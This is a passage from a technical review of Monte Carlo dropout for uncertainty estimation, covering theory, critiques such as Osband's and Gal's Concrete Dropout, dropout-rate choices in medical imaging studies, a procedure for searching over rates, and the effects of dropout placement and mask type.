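The algebra soon becomes unmanageable with more layers, so Verdoja and Kyrki turned to experiments. They trained a small fully connected network, with one input and one output, on 32,000 examples at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5 and ran 300 passes for each input. In the first test the targets were noisy, but their mean was 0.5 at every input. The spread was the same for all inputs and larger at the higher rate.

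That result required removing the last layer's bias, a constant that the network adds to its output and that dropout doesn't affect. With the bias in place, training drove all the weights to zero and the bias to the answer, 0.5, so the variance was zero regardless of the noise in the data. This is consistent with the one-layer formula, because a constant can supply μ without any contribution from the weights, and zero weights have zero variance. Most networks have such a bias. Where the right answer changes with the input, the bias can supply only a fixed part of it, so by the same reasoning the spread should follow the distance between the output and the bias, not the output itself.

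In further tests the targets had no noise and followed various functions of the input. Without the bias, the spread grew in proportion to the output, as in the one-layer case. For a robot that measures distances, this would make the standard deviation at 10 metres ten times that at 1 metre, even if the sensor were equally accurate at both. Verdoja and Kyrki report that the effect had degraded their uncertainty estimates in an indoor navigation system. The effect is strongest when dropout comes directly before the last linear layer, and they expect non-linear layers after the last dropout to weaken it.

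Segmentation networks have such a non-linear step at the end, where a class score becomes a probability. For small spreads, the standard deviation of a probability q is about q(1 − q) times that of the score. If every score has a standard deviation of 10% of its value, the probability's standard deviation is 0.021 for a score of 2 (a probability of 0.88) and 0.007 for a score of 4 (a probability of 0.98). The probability's spread falls to a third even though the score's spread doubles. Spread that grows with the output is therefore mainly a concern for numerical outputs such as distances.

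### Osband's objection

In a 2016 workshop paper on the "dangers of dropout", Ian Osband concluded that dropout with a fixed rate measures risk (aleatoric uncertainty), not uncertainty about the model. As *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) summarises his point, the distribution over weights does not concentrate as data accumulate, which is unexpected in a Bayesian model.

The one-layer results support half of this. The spread was the same after 3,200 examples as after 3 million, so it can't be uncertainty about the model. But it also barely changed when the noise variance rose a hundredfold, so it doesn't measure risk either.

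Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same one-layer spread and then prove a result for any architecture. Repeating every training example the same number of times doesn't change the average loss for any setting of the weights, so the best weights and, at a fixed dropout rate, the spread don't change either. Real new data are not copies, so the case is, as they say, "somewhat contrived", but independent measurements that keep confirming the same relationship are close to it.

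In their example of the harm, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. For each choice it draws one dropout mask and takes the option that looks better under that mask, a strategy called Thompson sampling. With a proper posterior, the spread of the estimates shrinks and wrong choices become rare, but with dropout the agent keeps making wrong choices at a constant rate. If the options succeed 50% and 60% of the time, and each success rate is estimated by a separate one-layer network with 50 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, the two estimates have standard deviations of about 0.07 and 0.085. The agent then picks the worse option about 18% of the time, whether it has run a thousand trials or ten million.

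In a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Osband and colleagues found that the spread of dropout's predictions did not narrow with more data, while the spread of an ensemble trained on resampled data did. Results from agents that learn to play games are less consistent. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) tested dropout at a rate of 0.5 on four Atari games, where it did worse than the same agent with simple random exploration and sometimes worse than random play. But Gal cites a comparison in which dropout sampling scored higher on seven games and the plain agent scored higher on six. Game scores depend on much besides the quality of the uncertainty, so they are weak evidence for perception.

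Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, fitted a network to twenty noisy points and found that the dropout spread collapsed to almost zero wherever there were data. They warn that a large network trained to convergence may fit every data point, including outliers, under every mask. This is compatible with the claim that the spread never shrinks, because in the one-layer formula a very wide layer also has almost no spread, whatever the number of examples. Whether the spread is too large or too small, the architecture and the dropout rate mainly determine its size.

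### The reply: fit the rate to the data

Gal argues that the dropout rate is part of the approximate posterior, so it has to be fitted like the rest of it. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) add that when the rate is fixed, a network can lower its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but its predictions also depend on those weights. Their method learns the rates during training.

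Gal works this out exactly for linear regression. Dropout increases the squared error, and the increase grows with the rate, so a lower rate always fits the data better. The Bayesian objective also contains the entropy of the mask, which pushes the rate towards 0.5. The entropy term matters less as data accumulate. With unlimited data the best rate is zero and the spread disappears, as it should.

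The one-layer network shows how well this works with a finite amount of data. If the noise has a variance of 1, Gal's objective for n training examples comes down to choosing the p that minimises

$$\frac{\mu^2\,p}{K(1-p)+p} \;-\; \frac{2K}{n}\,h(p),$$

where h is the entropy function used earlier for class probabilities, and a negligible term for the size of the weights is left out. For 500 units, a mean of 10 and 3,200 examples, the best rate is about 0.25. The resulting variance is 0.065, some 200 times the correct 0.0003. With 32,000 examples the best rate drops to 0.0016 and the variance is ten times too large. With 100,000 examples the rate is about two in a billion, and the variance is now thousands of times too small. Fitting the rate makes the uncertainty shrink with more data, but not at the right speed. Osband and colleagues had noted that learning the rate comes with no guarantee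 about the speed of convergence or the remaining error.

Gal's experiment with a deep network shows a similar gap. The data came from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1, and the network had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned its dropout rates. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, most of the rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.2. The epistemic standard deviation also fell, but in Gal's plot it stays above 0.5. Ordinary linear regression on 10,000 such points would have an average standard error of about 0.014. A flexible network has more to learn than a line's two parameters, so a somewhat larger value is reasonable, but hardly one this large.

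Optimising the rate also gave Gal mixed results. In a network with four hidden layers, the Bayesian objective agreed closely with the likelihood of test data across dropout rates at one assumed noise level. At a higher assumed noise level, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, although 0.5 did worse on the test data. Gal offers several explanations, one of which is that the rate may be part of the model rather than the approximation, in which case the objective's values for different rates are on different scales.

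### Is it Bayesian inference?

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) take up that last possibility. In their reading, dropout changes the model by assuming that weights are often zero, then draws the masks from this assumption without updating it on the data. They call the method "essentially non-Bayesian".

One test of dropout used a problem with a known exact posterior, a curve built from ten overlapping bumps with unknown heights. Dropping individual heights gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves, and none of them is the true one. Dropout therefore gives the true curve a probability of zero, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between dropout's distribution and the exact posterior, is infinite. For five Gaussian approximations, it was between 0.8 and 4.2. The 1,024 curves also don't depend on which other curves fit the data about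 equally well, because training chooses one set of heights and dropout produces the rest by setting some of those heights to zero.

The zero probability is less serious than it sounds, because any finite collection of models fails this test, including an ensemble of separately trained networks, however good its predictions. Gal had already found a related infinity in the theory and proposed removing it with a prior over the finite set of numbers that a computer can store. The second criticism is harder to answer because it concerns the predictions. If the only alternatives to the trained network are copies of it with parts missing, they may not disagree in the same way as models that are consistent with the data.

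Other work keeps the training method but changes its interpretation. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* attributes the failure to concentrate to the fixed rate, and derives the usual training objective from a model in which dropout doesn't approximate a posterior. *Dropout as a structured shrinkage prior* treats the random masks as a prior that pulls weights towards zero. It also notes that dropout in deep networks can't be analysed exactly, which is probably why researchers haven't settled on one explanation. Despite this disagreement, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, still describe dropout as a useful Bayesian baseline, but stress that the rate and the placement of the masks determine its posterior. They prefer to learn a separate variance for every weight, but report that this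 method also often becomes overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and needs calibration.

### What carries over to deep networks

One part of the analysis holds exactly in a network of any depth. If the only dropout is directly before the last linear layer, with the usual division by 1 − p, the variance of the output for a given input is

$$\text{Var}[f] = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k z_k)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the output of unit k for that input and $w_k$ its weight. The one-layer result is the special case in which every product $w_k z_k$ equals μ/K. In general the products can have opposite signs. Two units that contribute +5 and −5 produce an output of zero with a large spread, so the proportionality between output and spread holds only as long as most contributions point the same way.

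The sum differs from input to input, so dropout can give some inputs higher uncertainty than others even though the rate is fixed. But these may not be the right inputs. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which the uncertainty was nearly uniform across inputs and failed to rise in regions without training data.

The factor p/(1 − p), by contrast, is the same for every input. With the trained weights held fixed, raising the rate in this layer from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies every variance by four. The order of the inputs stays the same, so the change affects interval coverage but not the error-detection AUROC. Retraining at the new rate also changes the weights, and dropping units in earlier layers also changes the later layers' responses, so the relation doesn't hold in either case.

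## Which dropout rates do medical imaging studies use, and what do tests of several rates find?

Medical imaging studies tend to use a few round dropout rates between 0.1 and 0.5, and many give little or no reason for their choice. But a rate that gives the right spread in one network can give far too much or too little in another.

### Rates in recent studies

Studies that give a reason for their dropout rate usually cite earlier work. De Sutter, Wuts and colleagues (2024), in *Modality redundancy for MRI-based glioblastoma segmentation*, cite a "recommendation from literature" for a rate of 0.3 in nnU-Net, a U-Net that adapts its configuration to the dataset, and 0.5 in SwinUNETR, a transformer-based segmentation network. *QCResUNet* (2024), a study of automatic quality control for tumour segmentation, takes its rate of 0.5 from a 2020 protocol by Jungo and colleagues. Zopes, Platscher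 and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Modal Segmentation of 3D Brain Scans Using Neural Networks*, follow an earlier method for brain scans.

In *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026) chose dropout rates based on the literature and trial and error. They used separate rates for grading an eye disease of premature babies, knee osteoarthritis and breast density. Wong and colleagues give no reason for their rate of 0.2. Wickremasinghe, Gibogwe and colleagues (2026) also give no reason for theirs in *Confidence Matters*, a study of heart scans.

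| Study | Task | Rate | Position | Passes | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Brain tumour segmentation | 0.2 | Whole channels | 20 | None |
| Wickremasinghe and colleagues | Heart segmentation | 0.2 | After each encoder convolution | 10 | None |
| Hoebel and colleagues (2026) | Eye disease, knee osteoarthritis, breast density | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | After each residual block | 50 | Empirical choice and literature |
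| De Sutter and colleagues | Brain tumour segmentation | 0.3 and 0.5 (0.2 in training) | Not stated | 30 | Literature |
| *QCResUNet* | Brain tumour segmentation | 0.5 | Main convolution blocks or self-attention block | 50 | Earlier protocol |
| Zopes and colleagues | Brain anatomy | 0.2 | After encoder and decoder blocks, none in between | 15 | Earlier method |

The same dropout rate in the table can add different amounts of noise, because the networks apply dropout at different positions. The breast imaging classifier in *Calibrated Transformer Fusion for Dual-View Low-Energy CESM Classification* also uses a rate of 0.2, but only in its last stages. The two large networks that extract features from the images have no dropout, so they add nothing to the spread of its predictions.

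De Sutter and colleagues also sample at higher dropout rates than they trained with. If dropout were applied only before the last linear layer, this would multiply the variance by 1.7 for nnU-Net and, as in the earlier example, by four for SwinUNETR. This matters less for their study because they compare combinations of scan types within each architecture and avoid comparing uncertainty between the two architectures.

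In the heart study, the resulting intervals were too narrow. One of its datasets has two same-day scans of each of 92 healthy volunteers. For the left ventricle's ejection fraction, the share of its blood that it pumps out per beat, the 95% interval from one scan contained the mean estimate from the other in only about 7% of cases. Correct intervals would do so about 83% of the time, because both estimates vary. Intervals from test-time augmentation did so in 27% to 34% of cases.

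The dropout rate may not be the main cause. Repositioning a person in the scanner changes the image, and dropout doesn't simulate that. Each of the ten outputs was also an average over five separately trained networks, which would by itself shrink the spread by a factor of about √5, or 2.2, if the networks' dropout masks were independent. Wickremasinghe and colleagues tested only one dropout rate, so their results can't separate these effects.

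A model's predictions can vary little between dropout passes and still be poorly calibrated. *Beyond segmentation accuracy*, a study of ultrasound images, reports a mean variance below 0.01 over 20 passes in every test fold, but an average ECE of 0.18. It warns that low variance under the chosen dropout configuration does not prove that epistemic uncertainty is negligible.

### Where 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 come from

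The dropout rate of 0.5 was first used for training. Luna, Luna and Figueiredo, in *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, describe it as a common choice for fully connected layers, which a U-Net doesn't have. *Accuracy, Uncertainty, and Adaptability of Automatic Myocardial ASL Segmentation using Deep CNN* (2018) credits the idea of measuring uncertainty with dropout to a lecture and a manuscript by Geoffrey Hinton, and describes the method for networks with a 50% dropout rate in every hidden layer.

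*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reviews earlier work and lists a single fixed dropout rate for eight studies. Six used 50%, one used 20% and one used 10%.

The study that uses 20% is a brain segmentation study by Roy and colleagues. Zopes and colleagues probably follow its method. They credit their source with measuring uncertainty by how much a structure's volume varies between passes, and other researchers credit that measure to Roy and colleagues. So at least one 0.2 in the table seems to come from an earlier study.

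The rate of 0.3 appears to come from a study by Camarasa and colleagues. De Sutter and colleagues cite the workshop version of that study and a 2023 paper on organ and tumour segmentation, without saying which supports which rate. In the longer version of the study, the network with the highest average Dice coefficient had a dropout rate of 0.3. It segmented carotid arteries, was trained on 69 patients and used random multiplicative noise instead of zeros. Camarasa and colleagues wanted to compare uncertainty measures, but their result for 0.3 concerns accuracy. The study is weak support for using 0.3 to measure uncertainty in a brain tumour network trained at 0.2.

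### Tests that mainly measure accuracy

Avci, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improving accuracy and uncertainty quantification of deep learning based quantitative MRI*, trained U-Nets to estimate how water diffuses through brain tissue from only a few images. They placed dropout in the decoder and tested rates from 0 to 0.7, with training data from 1 to 32 people. Accuracy was best at rates of 0.1 to 0.2, and averaging more than about 50 passes brought no further gain.

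The benefit of dropout depended on the amount of training data. With one training subject, averaging 100 passes reduced the error by up to 25% compared with a network without dropout. With 8 or more subjects, a single pass with dropout was slightly worse than no dropout for one of the two diffusion measures, by 3% at 32 subjects. The uncertainty maps highlighted abnormalities absent from the training data, such as a cyst, but Avci and colleagues did not test whether the spread of the predictions matched the size of their errors.

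High rates can also make training fail. Three of Camarasa and colleagues' 144 networks did not converge, and all three used a rate of 0.9 and only three or five training images. *Using uncertainty estimation to reduce false positives in liver lesion detection* (2021) compared rates of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, with five networks at each rate. Higher rates produced fewer false detections, but training became unstable above 0.5.

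*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, the broadest of these tests, trained nnU-Net at dropout rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on four datasets: knee MRI, MRI of the joints between spine and pelvis, lung CT and chest X-rays. The training sets ranged from 31 knee images to 1,029 lung nodules. At least three experts had outlined each structure, so the share of experts who marked a pixel could serve as the correct probability. The study compared the average of 30 passes with these shares. Results differed little between the rates, though they were slightly worse at 80%. The best rate varied by dataset, with 40% ahead on the knee images and 60% on the chest X-rays.

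Their main score would hide many differences, however. It extends the Dice coefficient to maps with intermediate values:

$$\text{GDC} = \frac{2\sum_i r_i s_i}{\sum_i r_i+\sum_i s_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the share of experts who marked pixel i and $s_i$ is the average prediction. Take a structure with 100 core pixels that every expert marked and 50 border pixels that half of them marked. A prediction that matches the experts exactly scores 0.900. If it wrongly gives the border a probability of 1, the score rises to 0.909, and if it gives the border 0, the score is 0.889. The score barely depends on the border, where nearly all the uncertainty is, and it slightly rewards overconfidence.

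The study also used a root mean square error, which does reach its best value at an exact match. But it computed all its scores from the average over the passes. The finding that the rate hardly matters therefore doesn't cover the spread between passes, which should grow with the rate according to the theory in the previous section.

Medical imaging studies disagree about the best dropout rate. A skin lesion study got its best result at 50%, a heart study got better uncertainty estimates at 10% than at 50%, and a breast cancer classifier did best at 20% when tested at 20%, 50% and 80%. The studies used different networks, tasks and measures, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

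### Why the most accurate rate may be badly calibrated

Dice depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. Suppose 95% of the pixels in a group are tumour, and one dropout rate gives the group an average tumour probability of 0.95 while another gives it 0.65. Both networks label every pixel as tumour and have the same Dice coefficient, but the calibration gap is zero for the first and 0.30 for the second. For numerical outputs, the usual error measures depend only on the mean of the passes, not on their spread.

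Luna and colleagues demonstrated the conflict outside medicine in a 2025 paper for the Brazilian conference ENIAC. They trained a network with five hidden layers and a dropout rate of 0.5 to predict California house prices, using 17,000 training examples. They then kept the weights fixed and varied the rate from 0.1 to 0.9 at prediction time, with 25, 100 or 1,000 passes for each of 3,000 test examples. The error of the averaged prediction was lowest at rates of 0.4 to 0.6, but the coverage of the 95% intervals kept rising towards 100% as the rate increased.

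They also show four individual predictions. At a rate of 0.2, none of the intervals contained the true price, at 0.5 two did, and at 0.7 all four did, but the intervals became very wide. For a house worth about $178,000, the interval ran from $93,000 to $223,000 at a rate of 0.5, and from minus $21,000 to $449,000 at 0.8.

These intervals include only the spread between passes, not the noise in house prices (the aleatoric uncertainty). A dropout rate that brings coverage to 95% therefore widens the spread to make up for the missing noise, and probably overstates the epistemic uncertainty.

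Too much dropout can make averaged class probabilities too cautious. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* reports an ECE of 0.022 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 0.138 at 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.066 to 0.238 over the same range. According to the study, averaging partly explains the worse calibration because it smooths the predicted probabilities, but dropout at prediction time helped to separate correct from incorrect predictions. Someone who only needs to choose cases for review might therefore accept the higher ECE.

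Training choices other than the rate also affect these results. In *Give me (un)certainty*, Hoebel, Chang and colleagues (2019) kept dropout after every convolution and made 10 passes, but changed the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and the size of the image patches. They split 131 abdominal CT scans into 63 for training, 13 for validation and 55 for testing. They measured certainty as the average overlap between the segmentations from different passes.

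For the liver, this overlap had a correlation of 0.89 with the true Dice coefficient in a network trained with cross-entropy loss and large patches, but only 0.59 in one trained with a Dice-based loss and small patches. The first network was also more accurate, with a mean Dice coefficient of 0.94 against 0.86, which may explain some of the difference. The study doesn't report the dropout rate, so it doesn't show which rate to choose, but it does show that a test of rates has to keep the loss and patch size fixed.

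### A search against a reference uncertainty

*Enhancing computation speed and accuracy in deep image prior‐based parameter mapping* (Hellström, Kurtser and colleagues, 2025) had a reference value for the uncertainty at every pixel, which most studies lack. Parameter mapping turns several MRI images into a map of a physical property of tissue. The study mapped T1 and T2, two time constants that describe how tissue returns to equilibrium after a radio pulse. Its method fits an untrained U-Net to a single noisy slice and stops before the network reproduces the noise.

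They took a synthetic brain slice, repeated the whole fit 100 times with fresh noise, and calculated how much the estimate at each pixel varied. This standard deviation is the reference, $\sigma_v^{\text{ref}}$ for pixel v. They then chose the rate with the smallest average gap,

$$\hat p = \arg\min_p \frac1V\sum_{v=1}^{V}\big|\bar\sigma_v(p)-\sigma_v^{\text{ref}}\big|,$$

where V is the number of pixels and $\bar\sigma_v(p)$ is the dropout uncertainty at rate p, averaged over the repetitions. Their earlier work had used a rate of 0.10 and overestimated the uncertainty, so they searched from 0.0025 to 0.10. The best value was 0.02 for both T1 and T2, a tenth of the rate that many segmentation studies use.

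The table gives the difference between the estimated and reference uncertainty, as a percentage of the reference, at the two ends of the distribution over pixels.

| Map | Percentile of pixels | Rate 0.10 | Rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 5th | −18% | −39% |
| T1 | 95th | +109% | +22% |
| T2 | 5th | −10% | −40% |
| T2 | 95th | +102% | +19% |

The lower rate removed most of the overestimation but made the underestimation worse. At the 5th percentile of the T1 map, the spread fell from 82% to 61% of the reference. If the estimates are normally distributed, an interval meant to contain 95% of the repeated estimates would contain about 89% of them at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one.

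Changing a single dropout rate moves the uncertainty of nearly all pixels in the same direction, so it can't both lower the values that are too high and raise those that are too low. At a rate of 0.10, the T1 uncertainties between these two percentiles ranged from 0.82 to 2.09 times the reference, a ratio of about 2.5. At 0.02, they ranged from 0.61 to 1.22 times the reference, still a ratio of 2.

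Hellström and colleagues suspect that pixels with high uncertainty, such as those in the fluid around the brain, had too much influence on the search. The criterion adds up absolute gaps, so a 20% error counts ten times as much where the reference is ten times as large. Dividing each gap by its reference would give every pixel the same weight, but this might lead to a higher rate and bring back some of the overestimation.

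The reference measures only how much the estimates vary with noise, so it leaves out any error that recurs in every repetition, such as the loss of fine detail that the network always smooths away. The search also used only one slice of synthetic data, and Hellström and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other patients.

The search was practical because each fit involves only one slice. They report about nine minutes for a synthetic T1 slice, so 100 repetitions take about 15 hours per rate. They consider a grid search impractical for conventional networks, which need large training sets.

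### How to search for a rate

Researchers can still run a small search on a conventional network, using held-out patients instead of a reference uncertainty to compare a handful of dropout rates. The following procedure avoids the main problems in the studies above.

1. **Split the data by patient.** Divide the patients into training, validation and test groups, and keep all images of one patient in the same group. Neighbouring slices are so similar that a network tested on slices from its training patients will look better than it is.
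2. **Choose the measure before seeing results.** Pick a ranking measure, a calibration measure or interval coverage according to how people will use the uncertainty. Decide also how much accuracy to give up, for example a Dice loss of at most 0.01.
3. **Fix everything else.** Keep the placement, the type of mask, the loss, the patch size and the number of passes the same for all rates. In *Validation of musculoskeletal segmentation model with uncertainty estimation*, the Dice coefficient rose from 0.941 with one pass to 0.947 with ten and then stayed there up to 50. Ten passes may therefore be enough for the segmentation, but a variance estimate needs more.
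4. **Space the rates by ratio.** A list such as 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 covers a wide range of spreads. If the best value is at either end, extend the list. A search that began at 0.1 would have missed the optimum that Hellström and colleagues found.
5. **Retrain for each rate, or vary the rate only at prediction time.** Retraining lets the weights adapt to the rate. It should use several random starts per rate, because two networks trained at the same rate can differ by more than two trained at different rates. Seven rates with three starts each require 21 trainings. Varying the rate at prediction time requires only one, but the best rate then applies to those particular weights and may be wrong for a network trained at that rate.
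6. **Check accuracy at every rate.** Discard the rates that exceed the permitted loss, then choose the best remaining rate on the validation patients. Evaluate the prediction that users will see.
7. **Confirm the choice on the test patients, once.** The winner's validation score is too good on average, because chance helps to decide which rate wins. Suppose that seven rates are equally good and that each measured ECE has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of the seven will then be about 0.014 below the true value on average.

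Published comparisons often vary the dropout rate and position together, which makes the effect of the rate alone harder to identify. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout* (2025), for example, varies both.

### The cost of a separate rate for each layer

The procedure above assumes one rate for the whole network. If each of ten layers can have its own rate, chosen from five candidates, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Training a network for every combination would take almost 27,000 years at one per day. Testing every combination without retraining would still take more than 18 years at one minute each.

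Limited validation data is another obstacle, besides computing time. Many combinations would produce nearly the same total spread, and a validation set of a few dozen patients would be too small to distinguish them. The best of almost ten million scores would therefore be due in large part to chance.

Sharing rates between layers makes the search manageable. With five candidate rates, using one rate for the encoder and one for the decoder gives 25 combinations. Tuning the ten layers one after another takes 50 training runs, but the result can depend on the order. If the first layers tuned produce enough spread, the search will end with low rates for the rest, and starting from the other end may give the opposite pattern. Learning the rates during training avoids having to try each candidate, since it adjusts all the rates together.

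## Where should dropout go in the network, and in how many layers?

Many segmentation networks have dropout only in their deepest layers, a pattern that became popular after an early test of six placements. Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015) ran the test in *Bayesian SegNet*, using a small network with four encoder and four decoder units. They trained it on CamVid, a set of road scenes with 11 classes, used a dropout rate of 0.5 at every chosen position, and averaged 50 passes. The published version of *Bayesian SegNet* (2017) has the same results.

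The overlap in the table is intersection over union, averaged over the classes. For each class, this is the area shared by the prediction and the reference divided by the total area they cover together.

| Dropout after | Dropout layers | Mean overlap, full network | Mean overlap, 50 passes | Correct pixels, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unit | 0 | 46.4% | – | 82.9% (one pass) |
| Every encoder unit | 4 | 53.4% | 54.0% | 81.6% |
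| Every decoder unit | 4 | 48.8% | 46.1% | 82.6% |
| Every unit | 8 | 54.2% | 54.0% | 79.8% |
| The central four units | 4 | 55.7% | 55.8% | 81.6% |
| The deepest encoder unit | 1 | 53.1% | 53.2% | 82.7% |
| The last decoder unit, before the classifier | 1 | 46.9% | 46.8% | 84.2% |

Kendall and colleagues chose the central four units, which had the highest overlap. They suggest that any good model of the data would detect edges and corners in much the same way in its early layers, while plausible models differ in how their deeper layers represent shape and context. The results in the table fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because no variant had dropout only in the early layers. Three variants have four dropout layers each, so the differences between 46.1%, 54.0% and 55.8% reflect position and chance, not the number of layers.

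This choice is based on segmentation accuracy, not calibration. Kendall and colleagues compared the six uncertainty maps only by eye and found them similar, with high uncertainty at object borders and on ambiguous objects. Even for accuracy, the best position depends on the measure. Dropout before the classifier gave nearly the lowest overlap but the highest share of correct pixels, probably because that share depends mostly on large classes such as road and sky.

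Most of the improvement also came from training with dropout, not from sampling. With dropout at the central four units, the full network reached 55.7%, up from 46.4% without dropout, and averaging 50 passes added only 0.1 points. Averaging labeled more pixels correctly than the full network after about 6 passes and stopped improving at about 40. These pass counts are for accuracy and don't show how many passes an uncertainty map needs.

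Recent studies still differ in where they put dropout. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) uses a rate of 0.1 in the deep blocks of a U-Net and none in the early layers, much like Bayesian SegNet. *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025) puts dropout after every encoder and decoder block. *Enhanced Uncertainty Estimation in Ultrasound Image Segmentation with MSU-Net* (2024) uses it only in the decoder, on the grounds that dropout after every convolution can make the network fit the data less well.

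### How position changes the noise

Dropout adds noise to the features at one point in the network, and the later layers determine how much of it reaches the output. For small amounts of noise, the earlier formula for dropout before the last linear layer extends to dropout anywhere:

$$\text{Var}[f] \approx \sum_{\ell}\frac{p_\ell}{1-p_\ell}\sum_k (g_{\ell k}\,z_{\ell k})^2,$$

where $p_\ell$ is the dropout rate in layer ℓ, $z_{\ell k}$ is the output of unit k in that layer, and $g_{\ell k}$ is the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes with $z_{\ell k}$. Each dropout layer adds its own term, so more layers mean more variance unless the rates go down. If ten layers contribute equally, a rate of 0.09 in each gives about the same variance as a rate of 0.5 in one of them. Real layers don't contribute equally, and the Rate-In method of Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore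 adjusts each layer's rate to its sensitivity. The approximation becomes poor at rates such as 0.5, because the masks in different layers then interact.

Later non-linear layers can block some of the noise from dropout. The most common kind, the rectified linear unit, passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. If a unit's input stays negative under every dropout mask, its output is always zero, so none of the noise gets through.

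Verdoja and Kyrki expected non-linear layers after the last dropout to weaken the link between the spread and the size of the output. Rectified linear units alone don't weaken it. In a stack of rectified linear layers without biases, doubling the input doubles the output under every mask, so the spread doubles. The link weakens when the layers add constants, as biases and normalisation layers do. Suppose a later layer adds 8 to a signal with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If the signal doubles, the standard deviation doubles to 0.8, but the mean output rises only from 10 to 12.

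If a U-Net halves the resolution four times, each channel at its deepest level has one value for each block of 16 × 16 pixels. Dropping one of these values changes the predictions for at least those 256 pixels together after upsampling, and later convolutions spread the change further. Dropping a single value just before a final 1 × 1 convolution, which combines the channels at each pixel separately, changes the prediction for only one pixel.

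This matters most for totals such as tumour volume. Suppose a structure covers 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 between passes. If the pixels vary independently, their variations largely cancel, and the estimated area has a standard deviation of only 10 pixels. If pixels vary together within blocks of 256, but the blocks vary independently, the standard deviation is about 160 pixels. If all the pixels vary together, it is 1,000 pixels, a hundred times the independent case, even though the uncertainty at each pixel is the same.

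**Skip connections.** A U-Net copies encoder features directly to the decoder, so some information bypasses any dropout at the deepest level. If a class score of 2 gets 0.5 from the deep path and 1.5 from a copied feature, 20% noise in the deep path changes the score by only 5%. Training at a high dropout rate may strengthen this effect, since relying on the copied features makes the predictions less noisy. Dropout affects the copied features as well as the deep path only if it is applied before the copy.

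SegNet's encoder passes directly to the decoder only the positions of the largest values in each small region, which the decoder uses to restore detail. Unlike in a U-Net, all feature values have to pass through the centre of the network, so central dropout may have a stronger effect in SegNet. The best dropout placement for SegNet may therefore not carry over to a U-Net.

Within a block, dropout can come before or after the normalisation and the non-linear function. If it comes before them, a dropped value may not stay at zero, because normalisation subtracts one constant and adds another. Later layers may then receive a positive value where the mask had set a zero. Two networks that both have "dropout after each convolution" can therefore react differently to the same mask.

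### Single activations, channels and frequencies

The type of mask also affects how much noise reaches later layers. Ordinary dropout removes individual values, called activations, from a feature map. Neighbouring activations tend to be similar, so later layers can recover much of what the mask removes. Suppose a convolution adds up nine equal neighbouring values. At a rate of 0.2, dropping them independently gives the sum a standard deviation of 17% of its value, because the nine disturbances partly cancel. Dropping the entire channel at the same rate removes all nine together, which raises the standard deviation to 50%. In this extreme case, a rate of 0.027 for whole channels adds as much noise as 0.2 for single activations.

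Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, argue that this leakage makes the passes too similar and the network overconfident. They start from an identity for averages:

$$(y-\bar p)^2 = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y-p^{(t)})^2 - \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p^{(t)}-\bar p)^2,$$

where y is the label, 1 or 0. The error of the average equals the average error of the passes minus their disagreement. If pixel A from the first section, with its passes of 0.90, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.50, is tumour, the average error is 0.115, the disagreement is 0.025 and the error of the averaged probability is 0.090. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more disagreement improves calibration as long as the individual passes remain equally accurate. They acknowledge that higher dropout rates usually make the passes less accurate.

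They compared four kinds of mask on three sets of small photographs. The masks removed single activations, 3 × 3 patches of activations, whole channels, or whole blocks of layers. For each kind, they chose the rate with the best NLL on validation data and averaged 30 passes. The table gives the ECE in percent, with the chosen rate in brackets.

| What the mask removes | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
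|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the convolutional layers | 3.20 | 4.52 | 15.7 |
| Single activations | 1.00 (0.35) | 1.60 (0.20) | 9.29 (0.20) |
| Patches | 1.06 (0.10) | 0.85 (0.10) | 5.45 (0.15) |
| Whole channels | 0.86 (0.20) | 0.89 (0.15) | 3.64 (0.15) |
| Blocks of layers | 0.53 (0.25) | 1.35 (0.10) | 3.08 (0.25) |
| Ensemble of five networks | 1.09 | 1.47 | 5.00 |

Channel masks had a lower ECE than masks on single activations on all three datasets, with by far the largest gain on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growing gap to task difficulty, but they also used deeper networks for the harder datasets (18, 50 and 152 layers), so depth could be the cause. The ensemble was less well calibrated than channel masks on CIFAR-100, but it was more accurate (78.4% against 75.4%) and had a better NLL.

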